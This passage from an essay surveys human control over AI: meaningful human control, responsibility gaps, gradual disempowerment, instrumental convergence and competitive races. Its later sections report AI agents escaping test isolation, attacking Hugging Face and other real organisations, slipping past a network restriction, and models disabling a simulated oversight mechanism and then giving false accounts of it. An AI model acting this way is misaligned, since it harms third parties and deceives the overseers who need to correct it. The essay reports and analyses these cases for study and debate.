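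The timing partly supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask, an economist there, also found lower pay among new workers in jobs exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already disputed the AI explanation for an earlier version of the payroll finding.

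Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap persists when they control for remote work, partly using data that Lambert and Schindler gave them. They also find that the gap is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks, and that it kept widening into 2026. Remote work doesn't easily explain either pattern, because most of the shift to working from home happened years earlier. However, the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. There is good evidence that young people in these occupations have fallen behind, but much weaker evidence about how much of this is due to AI.

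If AI is responsible for a substantial part, the distribution resembles the example of the ninety and the ten. Total employment can grow, and the winners could compensate the losers, but a graduate who can't find a first job receives nothing from a firm that now releases software faster. The harm could also spread later, because the experienced workers of the 2040s will come from today's beginners.

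### The optimists' case

The strongest evidence that technology brings a net gain comes from the last two centuries. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before they were five, compared with about one in twenty-five today. Average income per person has risen more than tenfold over the same period. Barbour lists other benefits that optimists cite, including more choice, more leisure and better communications. He also reports the engineer Samuel Florman's argument that critics of technology romanticise earlier centuries, when living standards were low and work was brutal.

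Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, draws on this record in an essay that Nielsen (2023) quotes at length in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. Buterin writes that where people can measure the effects, "the good massively outshines the bad", and that even a decade of delay would do great harm. This is an important point against excessive caution, because if a vaccine arrives ten years late, the deaths in the meantime also count as harm.

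Not all progress has come from technology. Nielsen notes that voting and civil rights were among the biggest advances in history, and that progress has sometimes meant giving up a technology, such as asbestos or the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Technology's effects have been good on average partly because people restricted the worst inventions, so it would be odd to use that average as an argument against further restrictions.

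Barbour replies to the optimists that an average also hides who was harmed. He thinks many technologies benefit one group and expose another to the risks, and that markets make this worse when wealth is unequal, because the luxuries of a few then count for more than the basic needs of many. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) adds that people judge a technology by its immediate benefit and miss effects that appear later or elsewhere. Since people can miss benefits as well as harms, this is a reason to distrust early verdicts in general, not only favourable ones.

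The evidence that technology has greatly improved health and income is overwhelming, and none of this shows that it has been a net loss. But a good average doesn't show whether a particular new technology will be beneficial, as Elmore argued about treating technology as one class. The gamble that loses 101 on average would also usually produce a long run of successes. And if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to look back on it, so such a history can't lower the average that people observe. Buterin doesn't rely on the average for AI either, because he considers AI a new kind of mind that could overtake human abilities, which makes it fundamentally different from other technologies.

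### Favouring technologies that protect

Buterin proposes that people keep building technology but choose its direction more carefully. He calls this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, so that fewer people die in conflicts and less depends on a powerful central authority. His example is Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade. He thinks its government is freer partly for that reason.

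Protection can be worth more than the technology it makes safe. If a defence cut the chance of disaster in the earlier gamble from 1% to 0.1%, the average outcome would change from a loss of 101 to a gain of about 80 (0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 20,000). The defence would therefore be worth about 181, while the technology brings only 100 even when everything goes well. People can also see that the defence is valuable without agreeing on the exact size of the risk.

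It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen points out that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. A missile shield protects the country that owns it, but it can also make that country more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine, which nobody would call a weapon, can be used to harm people if one group withholds it from another. Nielsen thinks it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, but people who spread false information frequently believe they are helping.

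Safety is also often a public good, which means that people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of it. According to Nielsen, the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. He complains that Buterin never explains how to change the market to make protective technologies more profitable.

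Nielsen worries mainly about "recipes for ruin", his name for dangers like the easily made bomb in Bostrom's example. He finds d/acc, Buterin's proposal, very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, better defences are a good start, but he suspects that the only sensible way to govern these recipes is not to discover them, and the proposal doesn't include a way to prevent their discovery.

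## Human control: what it is and who has it

People control a system if they can direct it, notice when it doesn't follow their directions, and correct or stop it. Someone using a hand tool usually has all three abilities. A person sawing a plank decides where to cut, sees when the saw drifts off the line, and stops pushing. When a machine runs by itself, people can have one of these abilities without the others.

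If a landlord puts a locked cover over an office thermostat, the staff will notice that the room is cold but can't turn up the heating. The crew of an airliner on autopilot can set the altitude and take over within seconds, but they first have to notice that something is wrong. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a faulty indicator light near Miami when the autopilot stopped holding its altitude, probably because someone had leaned on the control column. The plane sank so gently that they noticed only seconds before it hit the Everglades, and 101 people died.

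Suppose a user asks an AI agent to delete old files from a shared drive, and it starts deleting current ones at 150 a second. She sees the mistake at once and stops the agent after 20 seconds, but by then it has deleted 3,000 files, and she can't correct the result unless someone kept copies.

Noticing a harmful action is often the hardest part of control. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and its supervisor has time to check 60 at random. If three of the 600 are harmful, she will miss all three about 73% of the time (0.9³). More supervisors would help, but they can defeat the purpose of the machine. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. An expert could make the program safer by checking every diagnosis, but a clinic with such an expert wouldn't need it.

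### Whose control is meant

"Human control" can mean control by the user, by the maker, by the state or by humanity as a whole. For a commercial AI agent that runs on its maker's computers, the abilities are divided roughly like this:

| | Direct | Notice | Correct or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Gives instructions, within the maker's limits | Sees results and perhaps a log | Can end her own session |
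| Maker | Trains the model and sets the limits | Sees records from many customers | Can retrain or withdraw the model |
| State | Makes general rules | Relies on reports and inspections | Can restrict the model within its territory |
| Humanity | Acts only through agreements between states | Relies on what states and companies disclose | Acts only through agreements between states |

A maker that lets anyone download its model can no longer withdraw it. Control is weakest in the last row because nobody decides on behalf of humanity. An AI company can stop its own training run, for instance, but it can't make its competitors stop theirs.

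Someone can have full control of a technology while the people it affects have none. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) retells a story by the security writer SwiftOnSecurity about Jessica, a teenager with an old laptop. She can't afford antivirus software and has no time to learn about the free kind. Eventually someone records her through the laptop's camera, microphone and keyboard. Because the human in control of the laptop isn't Jessica, being assured that "humans are in control" doesn't help her much unless she knows which humans.

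### Four ideas of controlling machines

Elkus compares four accounts of the problem of control. One comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A thermostat works by feedback, comparing the temperature with the setting and switching the heating on or off. Wiener saw that more complex feedback machines could surprise their builders. A game-playing program can learn to beat its own designer if it is given the legal moves and a clear way of scoring them, and can adjust its play to score higher.

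The danger is that the designer asks for the wrong thing, like the sorcerer's apprentice in Goethe's poem, who enchants a broom to do his work and can't make it stop. Wiener's followers usually recommend specifying more exactly what machines should do and predicting what could go wrong.

Elkus points out that this fable takes the designer's point of view. Critics from the late 1960s onwards asked whose needs the designer was serving. Security experts, for example, have mostly worked for armies and large organisations, so they recommend products that are too complicated for Jessica. On this view, the people a technology affects should have a say in its design. But those people often want incompatible things, and knowing who shaped a technology isn't enough to predict what it will do. The military did much to shape the computer, for example, but hippies adopted it too.

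A third idea is that an intelligent machine might work against people. Alan Turing and his collaborator I. J. Good both predicted that machines might one day far surpass their makers. Elkus sees some truth in this, and mentions stories of simulated creatures that "learned to walk" by exploiting errors in the simulation's physics. But he complains that people who worry about such machines tend to imagine an opponent that is unstoppable by definition, because it foresees every move and can escape from any container. That is a fair objection to assuming an unbeatable machine, but it doesn't show that ordinary safeguards are enough, since a machine would have to get past only the safeguards it faces, not every possible one.

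Elkus finds the fourth idea, which is Winner's, the darkest because it doesn't require a hostile machine. People come to depend on technology and arrange their lives around it. For example, software users adapt to a bug until they forget it is a bug. Armies adopt computer networks to become more decentralised, but generals then use the video link to give orders directly to corporals.

### How people adapt their aims to their machines

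*Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) uses its title as a label for any claim that technology has escaped human control. Winner admits that the idea is "patently bizarre" on the surface and tries to explain why so many sensible people have believed it.

In large technical systems, Winner often finds "reverse adaptation", which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". The ordinary view of tools is that a person has an end in mind, chooses a means, uses it and judges the result against that end. Winner thinks this rarely describes large technical systems, where most people take part at only one point, often as consumers of the finished product.

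His clearest example is the American college entrance test. Computers scored multiple-choice answers, so the tests didn't measure writing. Pupils and teachers concentrated on what the tests did measure, so tests meant to measure how well schools achieved their aims began to change those aims. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that schools wouldn't value writing unless the tests required it.

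Organisations can also influence the ends they serve. A large organisation needs reliable supplies and customers, so its managers try to control whatever it depends on. They may buy their suppliers, sign long contracts or lobby the politicians who regulate them. Eventually the organisation helps to determine what people demand and what the law allows, so the public no longer directs it independently.

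None of this requires a machine with goals. Winner denies that the car drives itself, and says only that the relationship between car and driver isn't the one people expect. In reverse adaptation, the technology changes what people want, and they may then get it, whereas people facing a machine with its own goal would still know what they wanted and struggle to get it. The change makes problems harder to notice, because people judge a system by their aims. Once a school's aim is a high score, for example, rising scores look like success even if the pupils write badly.

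Reverse adaptation also differs from lock-in. A commuter locked into driving may still want a tram, but reverse adaptation would make her stop wanting one.

Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy whom Winner quotes, thought such theories distracted people from the decision-makers: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Winner accepts that this makes a great deal of sense and that his own approach is one-sided. Melman is right that identifiable people write the tests and could change them. But a new head of the testing organisation would still face thousands of schools whose teaching was planned around the existing tests, so replacing the person in charge might change little.

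A more serious difficulty is that people can gain new aims without losing control. Someone who buys a camera for holiday pictures and comes to love photography has adapted her ends to her means, but we wouldn't think she had lost control. Control probably depends on whether people can still step back and ask if the new aim is worth having.

### What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners wanted more than human presence, because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. But policymakers and designers lacked a detailed account of what would be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions, which they adapt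 from theories of moral responsibility and knowledge:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts. If the reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it does and what effects it may have, and also that others may justly hold that person to account for them.

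A system can give the right answers and still fail the tracking condition. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by checking for snow, because most wolves in its training pictures were standing in it. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

Suppose an army sends out a drone to find and destroy rocket launchers without a person approving each shot. The commander wants to hit launchers and spare civilians. To satisfy tracking, the drone must hold its fire if children are standing beside a launcher, and it must not mistake a farm lorry for a launcher. If its training pictures showed launchers only in open fields, it might pass every test in a field and still fail in a village.

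Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. The programmers may know that the drone confuses launchers with lorries but assume avoiding such mistakes is the commander's job. The commander may know she is responsible for the attack but overestimate the drone's abilities. Then no single person both understands the drone's limits and accepts responsibility for what it does. Better training for the commander could fix this. The army could also make tracking easier by using the drone only where there are no lorries or civilians, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists.

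On their account, a person might have meaningful control over the drone without approving each attack. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insists that a person must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Others think it is wrong to let a machine decide who lives and dies, however accurate it is. Tracking and tracing don't answer that objection, because they concern the quality of human control, not whether people may delegate that decision at all.

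Another problem is that the definition leaves open whose reasons count, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept. If a commander knowingly sends an indiscriminate drone into a town, both conditions hold, because the drone serves her purposes and she is clearly to blame. They reply that meaningful control is necessary for a system to be good but doesn't guarantee it. This is consistent, but it means that both conditions can hold while the people in the town have no control. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in the current account and tries to make the account easier for designers to apply.

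Tracking is also hard to verify because it depends on what a system would do in situations that haven't arisen, and testers can try only some of them. Neither condition explicitly requires an off switch. A missile that nobody can recall might appear to meet both conditions on most flights, and its lack of tracking would become obvious only when the commander had a good reason to change her mind.

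### Who answers for a machine that learns

Tracing is partly a response to Matthias's worry that learning machines can leave nobody responsible. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because no user expects that to happen.

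A machine that keeps learning after its sale has no such fixed specification. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers by experiment that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. The maker didn't program the gallop and the parents had no reason to expect it. A machine that learns by trial and error will also inevitably make some errors. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be justly responsible. He calls this the "responsibility gap", and he doesn't think society can realistically give up the machines that cause it.

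The natural reply is that makers and deployers are still responsible for releasing a machine they can't fully predict. A drunk driver who can't steer is responsible because he could have refused the drink. Sony could likewise have limited the robot dog's speed, whatever gait it learned.

The reply also applies to another of Matthias's examples, a learning lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer can't predict which passenger the lift will strand. But if it strands someone on one journey in 10,000 and the building has 5,000 journeys a day, this will happen about every two days, and the manufacturer can know that before selling the lift. Matthias says statistics don't settle who is responsible for an error, but they do show that someone knowingly took the risk. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling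 such lifts without a proper warning, though he considers this a separate point and adds that there may be no safer lift to sell.

The law can make someone pay even when nobody is to blame. Under strict liability, a developer would owe the injured child compensation even if it hadn't been careless, as the keeper of a wild animal often does. But criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, so compensation doesn't settle whether anyone deserves punishment, and sometimes nobody does. Matthias says that if a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars, society blames nobody and bears the cost. Such cases existed before learning machines, which may make them more common.

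Matthias later emphasised a different obstacle, arguing in The Irish Times (2023) that to close the gap, society has to take on big technology companies such as Google, along with wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". If that is the problem, holding those responsible to account is harder than identifying them.

### Why an agent is a poor fit for the word "tool"

A person using a hammer makes every decision about how to use it, while an AI agent makes many of the decisions between receiving a task and finishing it. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest difference comes from combining autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks).

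Systems with only one of these properties are the easiest to manage. A bot that bids in auctions acts by itself but does nothing else. A small language model can discuss many subjects but isn't very capable or independent. AlphaGo is superb at Go but can't do other tasks. A system with all three properties at or above the level of the best human experts could replace people entirely, and Aguirre would call it a "second species" instead of a tool. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Both can kill their owners, but only the tiger can act on its own.

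The combination makes each part of control harder. It is hard to give exact directions for everything a very general system might do. A supervisor may miss the mistakes of a system that knows more than she does, and if it acts quickly and alone, she may not be able to stop it in time. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that autonomy lagged behind the other properties but that the major companies were putting vast resources into it.

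Aguirre wants developers to build powerful "Tool AI" instead, and his idea of meaningful control is more specific than tracking and tracing. He thinks people should make the important decisions, and any system that acts on its own should have guaranteed limits on what it can do. By a guarantee he means a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. So far such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties, although he hopes AI will help prove much more.

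Someone who calls agents tools could answer that they still depend on people, who make the chips, pay for the electricity, set the task and can cut the power. Aguirre's own proposals rely on this dependence, since he wants governments to cap computing power with the help of the few companies that make specialised AI chips.

Owning the infrastructure an agent runs on gives the owner a way to stop it, but doesn't make the agent follow directions or ensure that anyone will notice in time when it departs from them. Nor does depending on that infrastructure make the agent a tool. An accountant works in her employer's building, on its computers and under its instructions, and she can still embezzle. Her employer can lock her out, but has to notice first. The OpenAI agents that attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack were also running on machines that people had built.

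People can sometimes control what they can neither understand nor predict, though Aguirre suggests they can't. Riders manage horses without knowing much about what goes on in a horse's head, because a trained horse mostly cooperates and a fence will usually hold one that doesn't. The argument that a superhuman AI system would be uncontrollable therefore needs two further premises, that the system would pursue something its owners don't want and that their safeguards wouldn't contain it.

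## How control over powerful systems can be lost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation where at least one general-purpose AI system is "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

The word "anyone" makes this definition demanding. If a user can't stop an agent but its maker can, only the user has lost control. The harm done by regaining control matters too. If a misbehaving system had spread to computers in hospitals, banks and power stations, a government might still regain control by switching them all off for a month, but patients would die and shops would run out of food. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its plan for such emergencies on the difference between regaining control being "extremely costly" and "impossible".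 It adds that even an irreversible loss need not end in extinction, although people would be stuck with whatever happened instead.

The European Union's code of practice for AI models has a broader definition of loss of control. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and doesn't mention how hard it would be to regain control. If an agent ignored its operators for a weekend, that would arguably count as loss of control under the European definition but not under the other one.

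The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active from passive loss of control. Control is lost actively when AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. It is lost passively when people rely on AI for so many decisions that they are no longer in charge, even though no system resists them. Competition can drive both kinds of loss.

### Handing over decisions

Handing control to an AI system usually starts with a sensible decision. Suppose an insurer uses one to decide 1,000 claims a day. The system gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $200, so mistakes cost $2,000 a day. Paying people to check every claim would cost $5,000 a day, so the insurer stops checking.

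Five years later, customers and their claims have changed, and the system gets 4% of claims wrong. Mistakes now cost $8,000 a day, so checking would again save more than it costs. But the people who could judge a claim have retired or found other work, and nobody has trained successors. If rebuilding the department costs $3 million and saves $3,000 a day, the insurer needs 1,000 working days, or about four years, to recover the money. The insurer may not know about the extra mistakes, because the checkers used to count them.

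Some evidence suggests that skills fade in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors who had used AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The doctors could probably reverse their small decline with practice, but a profession that had stopped training beginners would find it much harder to recover lost skills.

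*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voters and customers exert some influence on purpose. But a government also needs workers who pay taxes and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and this gives people some protection even in a dictatorship. That protection is weaker in rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and so depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily.

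If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose much of this protection. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and as they shrank, people would lose power as customers. Governments could tax AI profits instead of workers and staff their security forces with machines that carry out every order. Society could move away from what people want even if no AI system sought power and each did exactly what its owner asked.

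The process would continue because firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to firms that didn't, and because people would stop learning skills they expected machines to take over, which would make them need the machines more. Remedies could also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would starve, but the government would no longer need its citizens, who would rely on it for their income.

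Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to stop or slow this. Governments could track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, require human oversight of critical ones, and tax AI revenue to support human work. People might also have AI delegates represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that imposed one alone could fall behind.

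One objection to this argument is that the people who own the AI systems might stay in control. If they did, humanity wouldn't have lost control in the strict sense, although nearly everyone else would be just as powerless. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so the example doesn't show that owners can lose power to machines.

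Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in this story hardly fight back and that all the feedback in it makes matters worse. In real societies, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and come into conflict. They can also react to something before it happens, as when customers hear a rumour about a healthy bank and ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society before the AI itself does.

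The objection is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But wealth doesn't guarantee that companies would succeed, and the paper gives little reason to think they usually would.

History supports neither side completely. In replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne know of no good example of unrest over jobs leading to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites failed, and such protests have mostly caused delays. The nearest exception is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. A strike also works only while the employer needs the strikers, so people would have to resist early, when the harm was still small and easy to doubt.

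### A system that resists correction

The second route requires a system that acts to keep people from correcting it. The usual reason for expecting one is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. Steve Omohundro set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A capable AI agent has some goal and chooses means that serve it.
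2. A few means serve almost any goal. They include staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.
3. So capable agents will tend to use these means, whatever their goals are.
4. People who switch an agent off, retrain it or restrict its access take these means away.
5. So a capable agent will tend to resist correction, unless its goal gives it a reason not to.
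6. If the agent is more capable than the safeguards around it, it will succeed.

Omohundro gives the example of a robot that plays chess. It can't win games while it is off, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to stay on, even if nobody has given it a fear of death.

The argument applies even if the agent isn't conscious and hates no one. It is most worrying when the agent is misaligned, meaning its goal differs from what people intended. Misalignment can happen by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in a game where a coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

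Step 5 depends on how good the safeguards are. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 to an agent and anything else is worth 0, and there is a 10% chance that people will switch it off before it finishes. If the agent cooperates, it can expect 90. If it resists, it succeeds with probability *r* and is otherwise shut down, so it can expect 100*r*. It therefore does better by cooperating as long as *r* is below 90%. An agent could behave well for years, then begin to resist once it became more capable or its supervisors became careless, without any change in its goal.

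The same calculation suggests two ways to block this route. Developers can lower *r* with better monitoring and fewer permissions. They can also try to build an agent that treats correction as part of doing its job well, so that being switched off is no longer worth 0. The second would be better because it wouldn't depend on people staying ahead of the agent, but nobody knows how to do it reliably or check that it has worked.

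Experiments have produced simple versions of this behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how some models, when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The wording of the instructions weakens this evidence, because a human employee given the same instructions might also ignore a rule. But people do give careless instructions, and a safe system would have to handle them.

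### Whether most goals really lead to power

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory, the study of rational choice, to examine step 3. He asks what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do, and finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, protect its existing desires and give it more choices later. He finds no such leaning towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to fears of catastrophe.

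An example shows where such a leaning comes from. Suppose an agent ranks four outcomes in a random order. One door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room where the agent can choose among the other three. The agent's favourite outcome is behind the second door three times out of four, so it will usually choose that door. If each door led to only one outcome, the agent would be equally likely to choose either. This would be true even if one of the outcomes was a world in which the agent had been switched off, because a random ranking is as likely to favour that world as any other.

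Gallow's result shows that rationality alone doesn't make an agent seek power. It is less informative about real AI agents, because their goals aren't random. Developers train them to complete tasks, and an agent that is switched off can't complete any. The argument only needs to hold for the goals that developers are likely to produce, not for nearly all possible goals.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that the traditional argument may fail if people know nothing about an AI system's goals, and suggest adding assumptions about its surroundings instead. For example, people might keep destroying AI systems to replace them with better ones, take whatever they produce and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for self-preservation would then be more likely to end in catastrophe. The risk is the product of three probabilities: that the AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat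 it very badly, and that this leads to catastrophe. If these were, for example, 50%, 30% and 20%, the risk would be 3%. Cappelen and colleagues consider that enough for their argument, since they treat instrumental convergence as only one of several reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed.

Christian Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the original claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He thinks it is partly true, but that people often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power unless they know what it wants. He finds the claim more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If he is right, the behaviour of today's agents is a poor guide to how those agents, which matter most, would behave.

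Another critic, Rory Svarc, questions whether conflict would lead to disaster, since countries have conflicting goals and seek power yet rarely destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because their strength is comparable, whereas people might have no way to deter an AI system vastly more powerful than they are.

Leonard Dung points out that if there were many superhuman AI systems, the aligned ones might be able to restrain the rest. Suppose each system has an even chance of being aligned. With a single dominant system, humanity has a 50% chance of survival. With many systems that bargain, about half would be aligned, and humanity might be guaranteed roughly half the world's resources. Most people would prefer that to a 50% chance of survival. Cappelen and colleagues find the comparison too simple, because the systems might fight instead of bargaining,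 the misaligned ones might still be able to destroy humanity easily, and making a system safe might also make it weaker.

### When nobody can afford to slow down

In the third route, each company may control its own systems while nobody controls how fast all of them advance. The rivals would all prefer a slower pace, but each would lose by slowing down alone, as in the race between developers. Every advance by one then gives the others a reason to hurry. An agreement could stop this if the parties could check compliance and punish cheating.

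Competition makes people hand over decisions sooner. The insurer that stopped checking claims saved $3 on each one and can use some of that to lower its prices. Its rivals then have to match those prices or lose business, even if they would have preferred to keep their checkers. Governments are under similar pressure if they expect armies that wait for human approval to lose to armies that don't.

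It also leaves less time to find out whether a system will resist correction. Suppose testers have a 10% chance each week of finding a dangerous flaw. They have a 72% chance of finding it in twelve weeks (1 − 0.9¹²), but only a 34% chance in four (1 − 0.9⁴). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such pressure may also lead companies to cut back on safeguards, for example by giving systems more access and permissions.

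The three routes are most dangerous in combination, and together they can be a severe problem even if none is severe alone. A company that has handed most of its research to AI agents has fewer people who could notice that the agents are pursuing unintended goals. If someone does notice, the company may be unable to continue its work without the agents. And if a rival is only weeks behind, managers have a reason to keep the agents running while they investigate.

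Democratic governments could pass laws to interrupt this sequence, but they usually act only when voters demand it. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI accident might give lawmakers the opportunity to act. They doubt that unrest over lost jobs would work as well, since discontented workers in the United States have little influence on Chinese policy, and countries that kept using AI would gain an economic lead.

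### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's independent investigation, published in August, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

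The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. It then moved to contain them, and later paused some of its training for two weeks.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. While testing its models' hacking skills, it had set up some evaluations incorrectly, and three models had broken into three real organisations. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Some of the evaluations dated back to April, months before the disclosure. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

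On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a much wider pause.

These agents clearly exceeded their authority, because permission to attack a practice target doesn't include permission to attack a company. METR's account of the motive also resembles step 2 of the argument from instrumental convergence, because the agents seem to have sought unauthorized access as a means to something else. But seeking access to improve a score is much less than seeking power over people, and it doesn't show that the agents would have resisted being shut down.

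The companies regained control within days or weeks, at a cost they could bear, so none of these incidents meets the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to meeting the European definition, since OpenAI could hardly direct its agents reliably while it didn't know what they were doing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for a loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that allows it. The report, published in February, found only rudimentary signs of the relevant capabilities, mostly in laboratories. The summer's events make that assessment look dated, at least for hacking and for coordination between agents. They are less clear evidence of a harmful propensity, because the developers had asked the agents to hack something. The environment resulted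 partly from a mistake by the developers, and is probably the easiest of the three to fix.

### The case for treating AI as normal

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can control AI much as they control other powerful technologies. They class electricity as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to spread over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when the technology doesn't. In the meantime, people can use familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes.

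Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power. Even a very capable system can do only limited damage until someone lets it make important decisions. They think owners will allow this only after the system has proved reliable in less important work. A system that would cause a catastrophe by taking an instruction too literally would already have failed at simpler jobs.

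This is a good answer to stories in which someone gives an untested machine control of the world's factories. It works less well for the incidents of 2026, which happened during testing and training, before the agents had to prove themselves to a customer. It also assumes that a good record predicts later good behaviour. In the earlier calculation, the agent cooperates while resistance would probably fail, so it could build an excellent record and still resist after a promotion. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that monitoring should continue after the promotion, which would help as long as the monitors could still understand what the agent was doing.

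Slow adoption also offers less protection against the first route. Cars took decades to spread, and people still ended up in suburbs where they couldn't live without one. But slowness does give people time to notice and object, as Jedlička expects them to. So far, "normal technology" describes most of what has happened fairly well. Companies contained the agents by ordinary means, and most American firms still don't use AI. The disagreement is mainly about whether those means would still work on systems much more capable than today's, and past success with weaker systems can't settle that.

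Other sceptics criticise the quality of the research. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI in *AI going rogue?*. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. A considerable number of the papers linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious or sentient, including one that divided history into the periods before and after AI acquires self-consciousness.

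This is a fair criticism of those papers, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on consciousness. A program that avoids shutdown is hard to stop whether or not it feels anything. Bareis and colleagues also searched only two academic databases, although much of the debate takes place elsewhere, and they did so in September 2024, well before the incidents. Their complaint that the papers neglect politics is harder to answer, since all three routes depend on what companies and governments decide to do.

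### Whom the warnings serve

O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the loudest warnings about superintelligence come from the people building it and serve their interests. If AI might destroy humanity, the companies that understand it seem indispensable. If it is also inevitable, a responsible company should build it first, which requires enormous investment and little interference. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to the harm AI already does, such as when software sets the pace for warehouse workers or directs police to neighbourhoods along racial lines.

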